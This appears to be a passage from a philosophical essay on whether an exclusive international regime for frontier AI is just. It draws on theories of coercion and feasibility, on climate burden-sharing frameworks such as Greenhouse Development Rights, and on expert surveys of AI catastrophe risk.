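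The philosopher Matt Zwolinski objects in *Are markets coercive?* (2026) that Hale's reasoning makes the idea of coercion useless for criticism. It implies that a person who declines to donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it. If every refusal is coercive, calling a chip ban coercive is no special complaint against it. Zwolinski would identify coercion without moral premises, as a restriction on other people's options that somebody imposes with institutional power behind it. He would then judge how much the coercion matters by how important the lost options are, what alternatives remain and how directly the restriction controls people.

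By these measures, a chip ban that leaves a country able to rent good AI systems from several suppliers is a lesser restriction than one that also cuts off its hospitals' software. A graded answer is more useful than a simple yes or no, but it doesn't settle the moral dispute, because the parties would then disagree about how important it is for a state to build frontier AI itself.

The circularity objection is right that an entitlement baseline needs a premise about rights. Berman (2002), in *The Normative Functions of Coercion Claims*, goes further and holds that non-moral facts alone cannot settle questions about coercion. But needing such a premise is a fault only if the premise has no independent support. Everyone can accept that the slave had a right not to be beaten without first deciding whether the owner's proposal was a threat. There is no comparable agreement on a right to develop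 frontier AI, so anyone who relies on such a right has to argue for it.

### A right to develop and a duty not to endanger

One possible basis for an entitlement to AI is sovereign equality, the principle that states have equal legal standing and may generally do what international law does not forbid. This supports a liberty to develop AI, meaning that a state does nothing wrong by building it. But a liberty does not oblige anyone else to help, just as a person who is free to open a bakery can't demand flour from a mill. Sovereign equality is therefore a better argument against blocking other sellers from supplying a state, or attacking its data centres, than against declining to sell to it.

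Human rights provide a different basis for entitlement. The UN General Assembly declared a right to development in 1986, and poorer countries have made related claims in climate talks. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. These rights support a claim to AI's benefits for health, education and income. They don't obviously support a claim to train the most capable models, since a country can benefit from a model it didn't train, just as it can benefit from a vaccine it didn't manufacture. A regime could satisfy much of the claim to benefits by giving excluded states reliable access to safe systems, but access that members could cut off at will would be a poor substitute.

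Pogge's argument about natural resources is harder to apply to chips, because people make them rather than find them. It fits training data slightly better, because developers have trained their models on text and images from people all over the world, most of whom received nothing for it. That might justify a share of the profits, but it falls well short of justifying a right to build a rival model.

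A specific promise would be the firmest basis for an entitlement. If a state gave up frontier development in return for access to chips and the members later withheld the chips, the state could complain that they had broken the agreement, without relying on any theory of development.

All of these rights, except the one based on the promise, must also be weighed against a duty not to expose other people to serious danger. Nobody has a right to store explosives in a block of flats, however useful they might be. If frontier development carries a real risk of global catastrophe, a state's liberty does not include developing it carelessly, and a regime that prevents careless development takes away nothing the state was entitled to. This is the best reply a defender of exclusion can make within the entitlement view, and it works even if the excluded state would have been better off in a race.

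But the duty applies to members as well. A state that can meet the same safety standards as the members has a strong claim to the same permission, much as anyone who passes the driving test may drive. If no state can develop frontier AI safely, the members are endangering the excluded states without their consent, and those states are entitled to a halt. The duty therefore justifies exclusion only where there is a real difference in safety between members and excluded states. As the discussion of a halt showed, such a difference is easier to establish for misuse than for loss of control.

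The invented numbers from the first section show how much depends on which right one accepts. If excluded states have a right to take part on equal terms, the inclusive regime gives a rough measure of what they are owed. If they have only a right not to be exposed to frontier risks, the halt is the closest match. If they have a liberty to develop without interference, the race is the closest match.

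*Value to each group (invented numbers)*

| Right that sets the baseline | Nearest arrangement | Capable excluded states (47.5 under exclusion) | Poorer states (38 under exclusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal participation | Inclusive regime | 69 | 50.6 |
| Freedom from frontier risks | Global halt | 54.5 | 37.6 |
| Development without interference | Race | 56 | 32 |

The capable excluded states get less than their entitlement in every row, while the poorer states get less than theirs only in the first. These matches assume that the duty not to endanger others leaves the right in each row intact. If the members could develop frontier AI safely and the capable excluded states could not, the excluded states would have no right to equal participation or to the freedom they would have in a race, and they might be able to claim only 47.5.

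## How climate negotiators set baselines for development rights

Governments have argued since the early 1990s over what a state is entitled to when the shared danger of climate change calls for limits on greenhouse gas emissions. Emissions have usually risen as countries grew richer, so poor countries feared that the limits would keep them poor. States excluded from frontier AI might similarly fear being left behind.

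The legal starting point is the 1992 *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UNFCCC). Its parties agreed to protect the climate "in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", with developed countries taking the lead. They also affirmed that they "have a right to, and should, promote sustainable development". The preamble pairs each state's sovereign right to exploit its own resources with a responsibility not to damage the environment elsewhere. This resembles pairing the liberty to develop AI with the duty not to endanger others.

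Under this wording, states owe different amounts, but the parties did not say how to calculate them. They did not specify how to weigh past emissions against wealth, or from what year to count emissions.

### Four ways to divide a limit

In an invented example, a rich country has 100 million people and emits 15 units of greenhouse gas a year, while a poor country has 300 million people and emits 5. Without an agreement, the rich country would stay at 15 and the poor one would grow to 15. The two agree to limit their combined emissions to 12.

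*Dividing a limit of 12 units (invented numbers)*

| Baseline | Rule | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past emissions | In proportion to present emissions (15 to 5) | 9 | 3 |
| Business as usual | In proportion to projected emissions (15 to 15) | 6 | 6 |
| Equal emissions per person | In proportion to population (1 to 3) | 3 | 9 |
| Protected level of development | Projected emissions minus a share of the 18 units of cuts, with the rich country bearing 90% | −1.2 | 13.2 |

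The negative figure means the rich country would have to stop emitting and also pay for 1.2 units of cuts in the poor one.

The past-emissions baseline is usually called grandfathering. It favours countries and companies that already emit a lot, and it influenced both the Kyoto climate negotiations and the EU's emissions trading system, according to *The effects of fair allocation principles on energy system model designs* (2024). The best argument for it is that people have built their working lives around existing industries and would suffer if these closed suddenly. But it gives the largest allowance to whoever has polluted most, and its standing as a principle of justice is disputed.

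A business-as-usual baseline is a projection of what a country would emit without new climate policies. It suits fast-growing economies because it allows for future growth. South Korea, Indonesia and Mexico stated their pledges for 2020 as cuts below such a projection. A government can inflate the projection because nobody can observe the future it describes.

These two baselines are non-moralized. The other two, equal emissions per person and a protected level of development, start from what people are owed. India was the best-known advocate of equal emissions per person, which rich countries resisted. Protecting a level of development fits the position of negotiators from poorer countries, who consistently said that lifting their people out of poverty came first and that cutting emissions must not get in the way.

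### Greenhouse Development Rights

In *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework* (2008), Baer, Athanasiou and colleagues turned this priority into a formula. Their work grew out of the per-person approach, but they concluded that it was too late for equal emission rights. The world had already used up most of the emissions it could safely release, and an equal share of the rest would be too small for poor countries to develop on. They therefore divided the cost of dealing with climate change instead of the right to emit.

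Baer and colleagues began with an income threshold below which people carry no burden. The economist Lant Pritchett had estimated that people typically reach acceptable levels of basic goods, such as primary schooling, at about $16 a day. They added 25% and set the threshold at $7,500 a year, adjusted for differences in prices between countries. About 70% of the world's population lived below it and accounted for only about 15% of all past emissions.

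A country's capacity is the total income its people have above the threshold. Someone who earns $10,000 adds $2,500 to it, and someone who earns $5,000 adds nothing. Its responsibility is the carbon dioxide it has emitted from fossil fuels since 1990, leaving out emissions from consumption below the threshold. Baer and colleagues chose 1990 because a UN scientific report that year made the risks widely known, though they accept that one could defend an earlier date. With each measure expressed as a share of the world total, a country's share of the burden is

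burden = 0.5 × responsibility + 0.5 × capacity.

Counting individuals' incomes instead of using the national average makes a large difference to a country's measured capacity. Baer and colleagues imagine two countries, each with a million people and an average income of $5,000. In one, everybody earns $5,000, so the country has no capacity. In the other, 99% of people earn $1,000 and the rest earn $401,000, so about 79% of the national income counts as capacity, which the average would not show.

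The table gives the shares, based on projections made in 2008. For comparison, the last column uses a different rule, under which every country pays the same percentage of its national income. That rule takes the existing distribution of income as its baseline, because a uniform percentage leaves every country's relative income unchanged.

*Share of the global climate burden (%)*

| | Capacity, 2010 | Responsibility, 2010 | Burden, 2010 | Burden, 2020 | Same percentage of income, 2020 |
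|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29.7 | 36.4 | 33.1 | 29.1 | 19.3 |
| European Union | 28.8 | 22.6 | 25.7 | 22.9 | 20.5 |
| China | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 14.2 |
| India | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 6.2 |

If the climate effort cost 1% of world income in 2020, India would pay about $11 billion under Greenhouse Development Rights and $58 billion under the uniform percentage. The United States would pay $275 billion instead of $182 billion. The choice of equal weights matters much less to poor countries than the threshold does. Moving all the weight from capacity to responsibility would raise the American share for 2010 by almost 7 percentage points and lower the European share by about 6, but it would lower India's by less than half a point.

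The formula still depends on a business-as-usual baseline. To turn burdens into emission limits, Baer and colleagues subtract a country's share of the necessary cuts from its projected emissions. For the United States in 2020, they subtracted cuts of 1,080 million tonnes of carbon from projected emissions of 1,640 million, leaving a limit of 560 million. A higher projection would have raised the limit, and they expected governments to try to manipulate the projections. They thought it better to make the projections public, so that other governments could challenge them.

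The resulting limits were far stricter for rich countries than equal emissions per person would have been. Under equal emissions per person, the United States would have had about 4.5% of the world's permits, in line with its share of the world's population in 2010. Under Greenhouse Development Rights, its allowance would fall below zero by 2030, so it would have to pay for cuts abroad even if it emitted nothing.

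### From Kyoto to Paris

No climate treaty adopted this formula or any other. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, only developed countries accepted binding targets. Most of these were grandfathered, meaning they were set as percentages of each country's own 1990 emissions, and the percentages were adjusted by bargaining. The EU promised an 8% cut, while Australia was allowed an 8% increase. Baer and colleagues found it unclear whether the negotiators had relied on national circumstances, political history or negotiating power. Brazil had proposed a method based on responsibility alone, as *Warming assessment of the bottom-up Paris Agreement emissions pledges* (2018) notes, but the other governments did not adopt it.

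Developing countries had no Kyoto targets. This protected their development, but crudely, because it exempted their rich citizens along with their poor ones. The list of developed countries also went out of date. When Baer and colleagues ranked countries by the average obligation of people above the threshold, 17 of the top 40 were not on the list, including Singapore and Saudi Arabia. An AI regime with a fixed list of members could become outdated in the same way.

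After governments failed to agree on a common formula at Copenhagen in 2009, they turned to pledges that each state wrote for itself. The Paris Agreement of 2015 made this the rule. It repeats the 1992 principle of differentiated responsibilities but adds that the principle should be applied in light of different national circumstances. Nearly every government has submitted a pledge, but few take full account of their historical responsibility, according to *A principle-based framework to determine countries' fair warming contributions* (2025).

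Each state now also picks the baseline for its own target. The EU measures its cuts from 1990, before the collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe. The United States used 2005, when its emissions were near their peak. In September 2025 China promised that its emissions in 2035 would be 7–10% below their peak, without saying how high the peak would be. India's main target limits emissions per unit of economic output, so its total emissions can grow with its economy. Each state has made a defensible choice that also suits its own interests.

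Outsiders have tried to restore a common standard. Climate Action Tracker's *Comparability of effort* describes how the group rates national pledges against a range of published views on fairness, counting both rich countries' cuts at home and their help to poorer countries. But *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity* (Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues, 2025) showed that such ratings can reintroduce grandfathering. Researchers usually draw a path from a country's present emissions down to its fair share, so countries that start with high emissions are allowed more.

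Suppose a country's fair share is 50 units a year and it emits 100. A straight ten-year path down to 50 allows it about 750 units, although its fair share over that decade is 500. If it makes no cuts for five years and researchers then draw a new ten-year path from 100, it gets about 1,250 units over the fifteen years. The original path, followed by five years at 50, would have allowed 1,000, so the delay gives it 250 more. Robiou du Pont and colleagues instead apply the fair share at once, even though no country could cut its own emissions that suddenly. They also warn against averaging the results of different formulas, because the average is a numerical compromise rather than a view about fairness.

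Courts have begun to limit what states may choose. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that governments do not have unlimited discretion over their pledges, which must reflect their highest possible ambition, but it did not calculate any state's share. *Towards a methodology for specifying states mitigation obligations* identifies the lack of a suitable legal method as one reason judges struggle to say exactly what a state owes. States can also leave climate agreements, as the United States did when it withdrew from the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the 1992 convention the same month.

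### What carries over to frontier AI

Carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it comes from. Governments can therefore divide a global limit into national ones, and a country that exceeds its limit can pay another to emit less. The risk from frontier AI cannot be offset in this way, because if one system escapes control and threatens everyone, restraint in another country does not cancel the harm.

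Dividing a right to frontier development could even increase the danger. If each developer has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 1% with one developer and about 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰) with ten. If governments instead split one developer's computing budget among many states, nobody would get anything useful. An emissions permit keeps some value when divided, but a tenth of a training run does not produce a tenth of a frontier model. A budget of 10²⁷ operations shared equally by 100 states would give each 10²⁵, a tenth of the level at which Stauffacher's binding rules would begin.

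States could sell their quotas, and most would probably sell to developers in the United States or China. That might share the profits fairly, but the same few states would go on building frontier AI and the rest would still be excluded. Quotas make more sense for running existing models under a halt, because using a model already judged safe adds much less risk than training a new one. The choice of baseline would then greatly affect how the quotas were divided. On Abecassis and colleagues' figures, the United States would get about 75% of the total if present computing capacity were grandfathered, but about 4% if shares were equal per person.

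The idea of a floor applies better to AI. It would turn the claim to AI's benefits into a guaranteed level of access, such as reliable diagnostic tools in every clinic. As in the climate framework, the regime should measure this for individuals, not just countries, because a country whose banks and ministries have excellent AI may have villages with none. But an AI floor would demand more of the members, because somebody would have to supply poor people with a service, whereas the climate threshold mainly excuses them from paying.

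Sharing costs by ability to pay also applies to AI, since inspections and access programmes need money. On Baer and colleagues' projections for 2020, the United States and the EU each had about 26% of the world's capacity to pay, China 10% and India less than 2%. If responsibility were measured by a state's share of AI computing and given half the weight, as in the climate formula, the United States would pay about 51% of the bill, the EU 16% and China 12 or 13%. The analogy is weaker for responsibility than for capacity, because past emissions have already warmed the planet, whereas most AI chips do harmless work and the feared catastrophe has not happened.

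Governments are some way from agreeing on such a bill. The World Internet Conference lists a UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity and a report by the Secretary-General on voluntary financing for that work.

Poor states may also have less leverage over AI than they had over the climate. Baer and colleagues defended their framework mainly on practical grounds. They argued that rich countries could not stabilise the climate without developing countries, which would not help if doing so threatened their growth. The members of an exclusive AI regime need the cooperation of states that could build frontier AI or supply the chips for it. A country that can do neither has little leverage, even if its moral claim is strong.

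Even in climate talks, where they had more leverage, developing countries did not always get the money and technology that rich countries had promised. Baer and colleagues trace much of developing countries' distrust to these repeated failures. They proposed a trial period in which rich countries would take on binding commitments first while developing countries acted voluntarily. Under a comparable AI agreement, members would provide access before excluded states gave up frontier development.

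## Which alternatives count as feasible

The test that Buchanan and Keohane propose counts only feasible alternatives. A defender of an exclusive AI regime therefore doesn't have to show that an inclusive regime or a halt would be worse if they can show that both are infeasible. In the invented table from the first section, ruling out the inclusive regime puts the exclusive one first without improving it.

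Buchanan and Keohane's condition does not define "feasible", and people often use the word loosely. In *The feasibility issue*, the philosopher Nicholas Southwood describes some common mistakes. People call a proposal infeasible when they really mean that it is unlikely or wrong. They also reject a whole idea because one version of it won't work. For example, someone may dismiss any carbon-neutral economy because it is impossible to have one without higher petrol prices.

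### Impossible, unlikely or costly

In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith define a state of affairs as feasible, roughly, if we could bring it about. They divide obstacles into hard constraints, which make an outcome impossible, and soft constraints, which only make it less likely.

*Understanding Political Feasibility* (Lawford-Smith 2012) distinguishes hard constraints, which rule an option out, from soft constraints, which make it less likely to succeed. Logic and the laws of nature are permanent hard constraints, but others are temporary. If the world has only 200 people who can inspect a data centre, no agency can hire 1,000 of them this month, but it could train more. Soft constraints include economic systems, political institutions and culture. For example, a country with a powerful AI industry can still try to regulate it, but the attempt is less likely to succeed.

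Hard constraints give a yes or no answer, while soft constraints make feasibility a matter of degree. Lawford-Smith measures the degree by the chance of success if an agent takes the best action open to it:

feasibility of an outcome = P(outcome | best available action)

Suppose a government could seek an inclusive AI treaty. If it only invites other states to join, the chance of a treaty is 5%, and if it also offers them chips, the chance is 30%. The treaty's feasibility for that government is 30%. This figure stays the same even if the government dislikes the idea or would find it very hard to pursue, because the formula assumes that it tries. If the government is unlikely to try, the actual chance of a treaty may be close to zero.

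Lawford-Smith thinks degrees of feasibility are more useful than a yes or no, since few serious proposals break a hard constraint. She would weigh an option's low feasibility against how good the result would be. Buchanan and Keohane's condition seems more like a pass-or-fail test, and they don't say how feasible an option must be to pass. A treaty with a 30% chance of success would pass if the test excluded only impossible options, but not if it required better than even odds.

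Some philosophers also call a proposal infeasible if it would be too burdensome. Southwood objects that this is a different question, because sometimes every option is very burdensome and people still have to choose one. Buchanan and Keohane avoid this confusion by listing transition costs separately from feasibility. These are the burdens of moving from one arrangement to another, such as years of negotiation while developers keep racing.

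Transition costs should not include what a state permanently gives up under the new arrangement. In the invented table, the members' value falls from 104.5 to 87.4 if the inclusive regime replaces the exclusive one. If that loss counted as a transition cost, a privileged group could use its own losses to rule out any arrangement that ended its privilege.

Feasibility also depends on who is supposed to act. Lawford-Smith imagines a vineyard whose grapes will soon go bad. A fruit-pickers' union could pick them in time, but a crowd of mostly unwilling strangers could not, because it has no way of making decisions together. "The international community" is often more like the crowd, so anyone who says that the world could halt frontier AI needs to name the governments that would do it. Southwood thinks this approach is incomplete, because institutions sometimes develop gradually without any one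 group building them.

### How an alternative would come about

An alternative that seems good in theory may still be impossible to bring about. In *Demands of Justice, Feasible Alternatives, and the Need for Causal Analysis* (2012), the philosopher David Wiens argues that anyone who says justice requires a reform has to give a causal account of it. The account should explain what produces the present situation, what would have to happen for the reform to take place, and how one would affect the other.

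Wiens's main example is Thomas Pogge's proposal for a levy on natural resources to fight poverty. A charge of $3 a barrel on oil would raise about $90 billion a year, or 0.14% of world output. Pogge concludes that the world could easily afford it. Wiens replies that a low price does not explain how governments with opposing interests would agree to the levy. He draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who showed that the same conditions can help and hinder cooperation. States that expect to deal with each other for a long time can enforce an agreement more easily, but they also bargain harder over its terms because those terms will bind them for longer.

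Permanent inspections would make an inclusive AI regime's rules easier to enforce, but they would also give every government a reason to hold out for a better training limit or a seat on the council. An advocate of such a regime has to explain what would end the bargaining, not only point out that governments already have the necessary tools.

Wiens also asks whether a reform addresses the cause of the problem. Some institutions help states that want the same thing but don't trust each other to do their share. They help much less when states want different things. If Katzke and Futerman are right that mistrust drives the AI race, inspections would address the cause. But if the leading states prefer exclusion because they gain from it, as the members do in the invented table, inspections will not change their minds. An inclusive regime would then need something else to bring them in, such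 as pressure from the allies that make their chips.

Defenders of exclusion have a burden of proof too. Wiens accepts that a weak case for a proposal's feasibility does not show that the proposal is infeasible. Someone who says the great powers will never share control of frontier AI is also making a causal claim, and should be able to explain what stops them from sharing it.

### "Can't" and "won't"

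Often the obstacle to an alternative is that states don't want it. A leading state might say, "An inclusive regime is infeasible because we will not join it." The philosopher David Estlund distinguishes what people can't do from what they won't do. Southwood borrows his example of doing a chicken dance in front of one's boss, which most people could easily do but certainly never will.

Wiens and Lawford-Smith both adopt the rule that when we ask what is feasible for an agent, we ignore its own unwillingness but count everyone else's. Wiens argues that if an agent's reluctance limited its duties, the agent would only have to make the reforms that already suited it. Other people's resistance counts because it is partly beyond the agent's control.

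An alternative can be more feasible for one agent than for another. In Lawford-Smith's example, Kim Jong-un could easily let North Koreans emigrate, but Australia can't easily take them in, because he won't let them leave. Similarly, if the United States refused to join an inclusive AI regime, that would be an obstacle for Kenya, but the United States could not cite its own refusal as an obstacle.

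The rule has some difficult cases. Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has a phobia of jellyfish so severe that he can't bring himself to try to save a drowning person. He would succeed if he tried, so the rule implies that the rescue is feasible for him, which many people find hard to accept. The closest political case may be a divided government. An American president might favour a treaty that the Senate would reject. The Senate's resistance is a real constraint on the president because the senators are other people, but the Senate is part of the United States, so the resistance is the country's own. The president can therefore cite the Senate to explain what he can promise, but the United States can't cite it as a reason for Kenya to accept exclusion.

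The rule also seems to offer states a loophole. The United States and China could each say that they would accept common limits if the other did, and so blame the other's unwillingness. This excuse is weaker for states that already belong to a regime together. If they can jointly decide to restrict outsiders, they can also jointly decide to admit them, so their reluctance to do so counts as the regime's own unwillingness.

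### Professor Procrastinate

A more sophisticated excuse starts from a puzzle in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986). Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. It would be best for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would never get round to writing it, and that would be worse than declining and letting someone else do it.

Philosophers disagree about what the professor should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes the issue as whether facts about how a person would freely act help determine that person's obligations. Actualists think they do, and conclude that the professor should decline. Possibilists think he should accept, because he is able to accept and then write.

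A government could borrow the actualist answer and say that it would cheat on an inclusive treaty, and that a treaty broken in secret is worse than an exclusive one that its members keep. But Jackson and Pargetter, who defend actualism, say in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) that the professor ought to decline and also that he ought to accept and write. He can't do both, but if he did accept and write, he would no longer have a duty to decline, because that duty depends on the fact that he wouldn't write. By the same reasoning, a government that would cheat should not sign the inclusive treaty, but it still ought to sign and comply.

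The professor has some excuse, because deciding to write today does not guarantee that he will write next month. A government that says "we will not join" could change that decision now. The puzzle better fits a government that would keep a treaty but expects its successors to leave, as the United States has twice left the Paris Agreement. That government has a good reason to seek terms that could survive a withdrawal, but its own country's unreliability gives it no claim on anyone else.

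### The kidnapper's argument

In the lectures *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991), the philosopher G. A. Cohen asked whether it matters who makes an argument. He discussed the British government's 1988 decision to cut the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Its defenders said that talented people would produce more if they kept more of their pay, and that this would benefit the poor. Cohen did not dispute the prediction, but he argued that the poor benefit from the inequality only because the rich would produce less without it, which he called "a constraint that they could remove".

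Cohen's best-known illustration is a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that these parents will get their child back only if they pay, and that they should therefore pay. A friend of the family could offer this argument as good advice, but the kidnapper can't offer it as a justification, because he makes the second premise true. *Justice for we but not for me* (2009), an essay on Cohen's work, does not treat a prudent payment as a just one.

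The argument for an exclusive AI regime can take the same form: some rules for frontier AI are better than none, and the leading states will accept only exclusive rules, so everyone should accept exclusive rules. A Kenyan diplomat could sensibly make this argument to a Brazilian colleague. If an American diplomat made it, the Brazilian could ask why the United States would not accept anything else, and the regime's justification would depend on the answer.

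The comparison with a kidnapper holds even though a kidnapper has no right to hold the child and a state is free to stay out of a treaty. Cohen's high earners were not criminals either, and the leading state is doing more than staying out. It is using its refusal as a reason to restrict other states, and the right to stay out of a treaty does not include a right to make rules for them.

The refusing state may also have good reasons, since inspectors might leak its secrets or its rivals might cheat. In that case it should rely on those reasons, which other governments can examine. If they are sound, the inclusive regime would be less safe than it looks, and the state can argue that exclusion is better without claiming that inclusion is infeasible.

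### What a third party should do

A state that cannot change the refusal has to take it as given. Southwood returns to the example of Professor Procrastinate to make this point. A journal editor who knows the professor will not deliver has a good reason not to send him a paper. The professor is in a different position if he turns the paper down on the ground that he can't finish in time.

The invented table shows how confident a third party would need to be before holding out for inclusion. Suppose that if enough states reject the exclusive regime, there is a probability *q* that the leading states give way and accept an inclusive one. Otherwise there is a race. With the table's totals (207 for inclusion, 168 for the race and 190 for exclusion), holding out is as good as accepting exclusion when

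207q + 168(1 − q) = 190, so q ≈ 56%.

A third party that cared only about the total should hold out if it thought the chance was better than 56%. The poorer states, thinking only of themselves, should hold out if the chance was above about 32%. The capable excluded states should hold out whatever the chance, because in this example they prefer even the race to exclusion.

Failure might not lead to a race, though. Suppose instead that failure would only delay the exclusive regime by two years, with a 2% risk of catastrophe in each year of waiting, and that a successful attempt would cause no delay. The break-even chance for the total then falls to about 31%, so an option that will probably fail can still be worth trying if failure would do little harm.

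A third party can give in to an exclusive regime without approving of it. Southwood suggests that feasibility limits what we can sensibly decide to do, but not what we can criticise others for failing to do. This is a problem for Buchanan and Keohane's account of legitimacy, which requires that those running an institution be justified in making its rules and that those under it have reasons to comply. If the leading states are the only obstacle to a better regime, their refusal may give Kenya a reason to put up with the exclusive one, but it does not justify the leading states in imposing it.

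Some third parties have more influence than Kenya. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan help supply the chips an exclusive regime would depend on, so their consent helps make exclusion feasible. They therefore can't treat the regime as something that will happen whatever they decide.

### Will great powers accept binding limits?

Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that cooperation on AI has stalled because neither the United States nor China can currently accept enforceable agreements. It says the United States has no incentive to limit its AI industry through international agreements, since it can regulate at home if it chooses, and that the country currently prefers to shield the industry from any regulation. The think tank says China "cannot accept" inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes.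 It concludes that lasting rules may come only after a crisis.

This is good evidence about what the two governments are likely to do, and it fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that verified limits of this kind lack precedents. But most of it concerns what the governments are unwilling, rather than unable, to do. "No incentive" describes a preference, and "cannot accept" most likely does too.

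The Chinese objection also applies to only one kind of inspection. Inspectors could count chips and check where they are without seeing the weights. Concluding from the objection that no verified limit is feasible would therefore be the mistake Southwood describes, of rejecting an idea because one version fails. Stricter rules, such as a ban on large training runs, might need more access, so the objection counts more heavily against a halt than against basic chip tracking.

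Chatham House wrote that rivalry between the two governments had brought discussions on global AI governance to a standstill. They have since opened a dialogue, but this weakens the claim only a little, because it shows that they are willing to talk, not that either would accept a binding limit.

This evidence also counts against an exclusive regime, so defenders of exclusion should use it carefully. If American reluctance to regulate makes an inclusive regime infeasible, it also threatens the domestic regulation that Belfield's plan depends on. If that regulation fails, the exclusive regime might restrict outsiders without making its members any safer, and it would then lack the low risk of catastrophe that was supposed to justify it. An exclusive regime does have the practical advantage of needing fewer governments to agree. Chatham House describes a US-led coalition called Pax Silica,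 based on shared interests in supply-chain security, which suggests that a limited group can already cooperate on chips.

### Three questions to ask

When somebody says an alternative is infeasible, one can ask who would have to act, what stops them, and whether they could remove the obstacle themselves. The table applies these questions to the obstacles Chatham House describes.

| What stops an inclusive regime | Who would have to act | Is the obstacle theirs to remove? |
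|---|---|---|
| The US sees no gain in binding its companies | The US government and Congress | Yes |
| China rejects outside access to model weights | The Chinese government, or negotiators who design less intrusive checks | Yes |
| International bodies lack the power to enforce rules | Their member states | Yes if they act together, but not for one state alone |
| Regulators lack staff, computing power and legal authority | Each government | Yes, but it would take time |
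| Countries disagree about basic facts and distrust the experts | Governments, scientists and the media | Only in part |

When Kenya decides which regime to support, it can count what is listed in every row as an obstacle. The United States can't count the first row, and it can count the third only to the extent that other states would block a change it was willing to make.

The fourth row would excuse a government only temporarily. Wiens holds that if a government could bring a currently infeasible reform within reach, it has a "dynamic duty" to start doing so. A member that says inclusion must wait until there are enough inspectors should therefore be training them.

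## Judging the comparison when catastrophe risk is deeply uncertain

If governments cannot build an inclusive regime, the exclusive one has to be compared with a race or a halt, and the result depends heavily on how likely each is to end in catastrophe. The comparison needs an estimate of the risk with the regime and another of the risk without it. Defenders of exclusion often start from a high estimate of the danger from AI, but that alone doesn't show that exclusion would reduce the danger. Similarly, knowing that a disease kills half its patients is a good reason to look for a treatment, but it doesn't show that a particular drug works.

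In the invented table, the exclusive regime brings total benefits of 200 if no catastrophe occurs, and the race brings 210. If *x* is the risk under the regime and *r* is the risk in the race, the regime has the higher total when

200(1 − x) > 210(1 − r), which is the same as r − x > 0.05(1 − r).

To make up for its smaller benefits, the regime has to cut the risk of catastrophe by up to five percentage points, depending on the starting risk. Cutting it from 11% to 5% is enough, since the total is then 190 with the regime and 186.9 without it. If the regime only cuts the risk from 60% to 59%, it fails the comparison by 82 to 84, even though the danger is far greater.

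### What the surveys measure

The research project AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers since 2016. It published the newest round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers who had published in leading venues and analysed 1,580 replies. It asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 round.

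The researchers disagree widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives a median estimate of 10% for the newest round, with about a quarter of respondents putting the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. Public figures are even further apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), and notes that people define doom differently and make different assumptions about how institutions will respond.

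These figures call for some caution. Only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and people at frontier companies are probably underrepresented because they publish less in the venues it drew on. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how an earlier round framed the question. In the 2023 round, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. But this effect is much too small to explain the gap between 1% and 25%.

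In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a different event, a disaster caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The institute collects predictions from AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public, then checks their accuracy. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article sums up the outlook for human survival as "probably" safe, with odds of disaster that are still worryingly high. The two surveys measure different things, since humanity could recover from a disaster that killed a tenth of it, and could lose control of its future without anyone dying.

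Neither question, as these accounts report it, specifies what governments do, so a respondent who says 10% is combining a forecast about AI with a forecast about politics. A commenter on Hanania's article makes this point, suggesting that some optimists expect governments to ban or restrict the technology.

Two researchers could give the same overall estimate of catastrophe risk and still disagree about the regime. Suppose both think there is an even chance that governments set up an exclusive regime. One expects a 5% risk with the regime and 15% with a race instead, which averages 10%. The other expects 10% either way. Using the invented benefits, the first researcher should prefer the regime (190 for the regime, 178.5 for the race), and the second should prefer the race (180 for the regime, 189 for the race).

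### Estimates that depend on governance

A few sources do attach a condition to their risk estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. This estimate has no matching figure for a world with regulation, so it gives only one side of the comparison. At a public event at Harvard, organisers adapted the AI Impacts question by adding the word "unimpeded", and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are likely to be more worried than most, so we can't tell how much the added word contributed to the answer being higher than in the AI Impacts survey.

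MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to a proper comparison. In it, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over 2025–2030 under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*.

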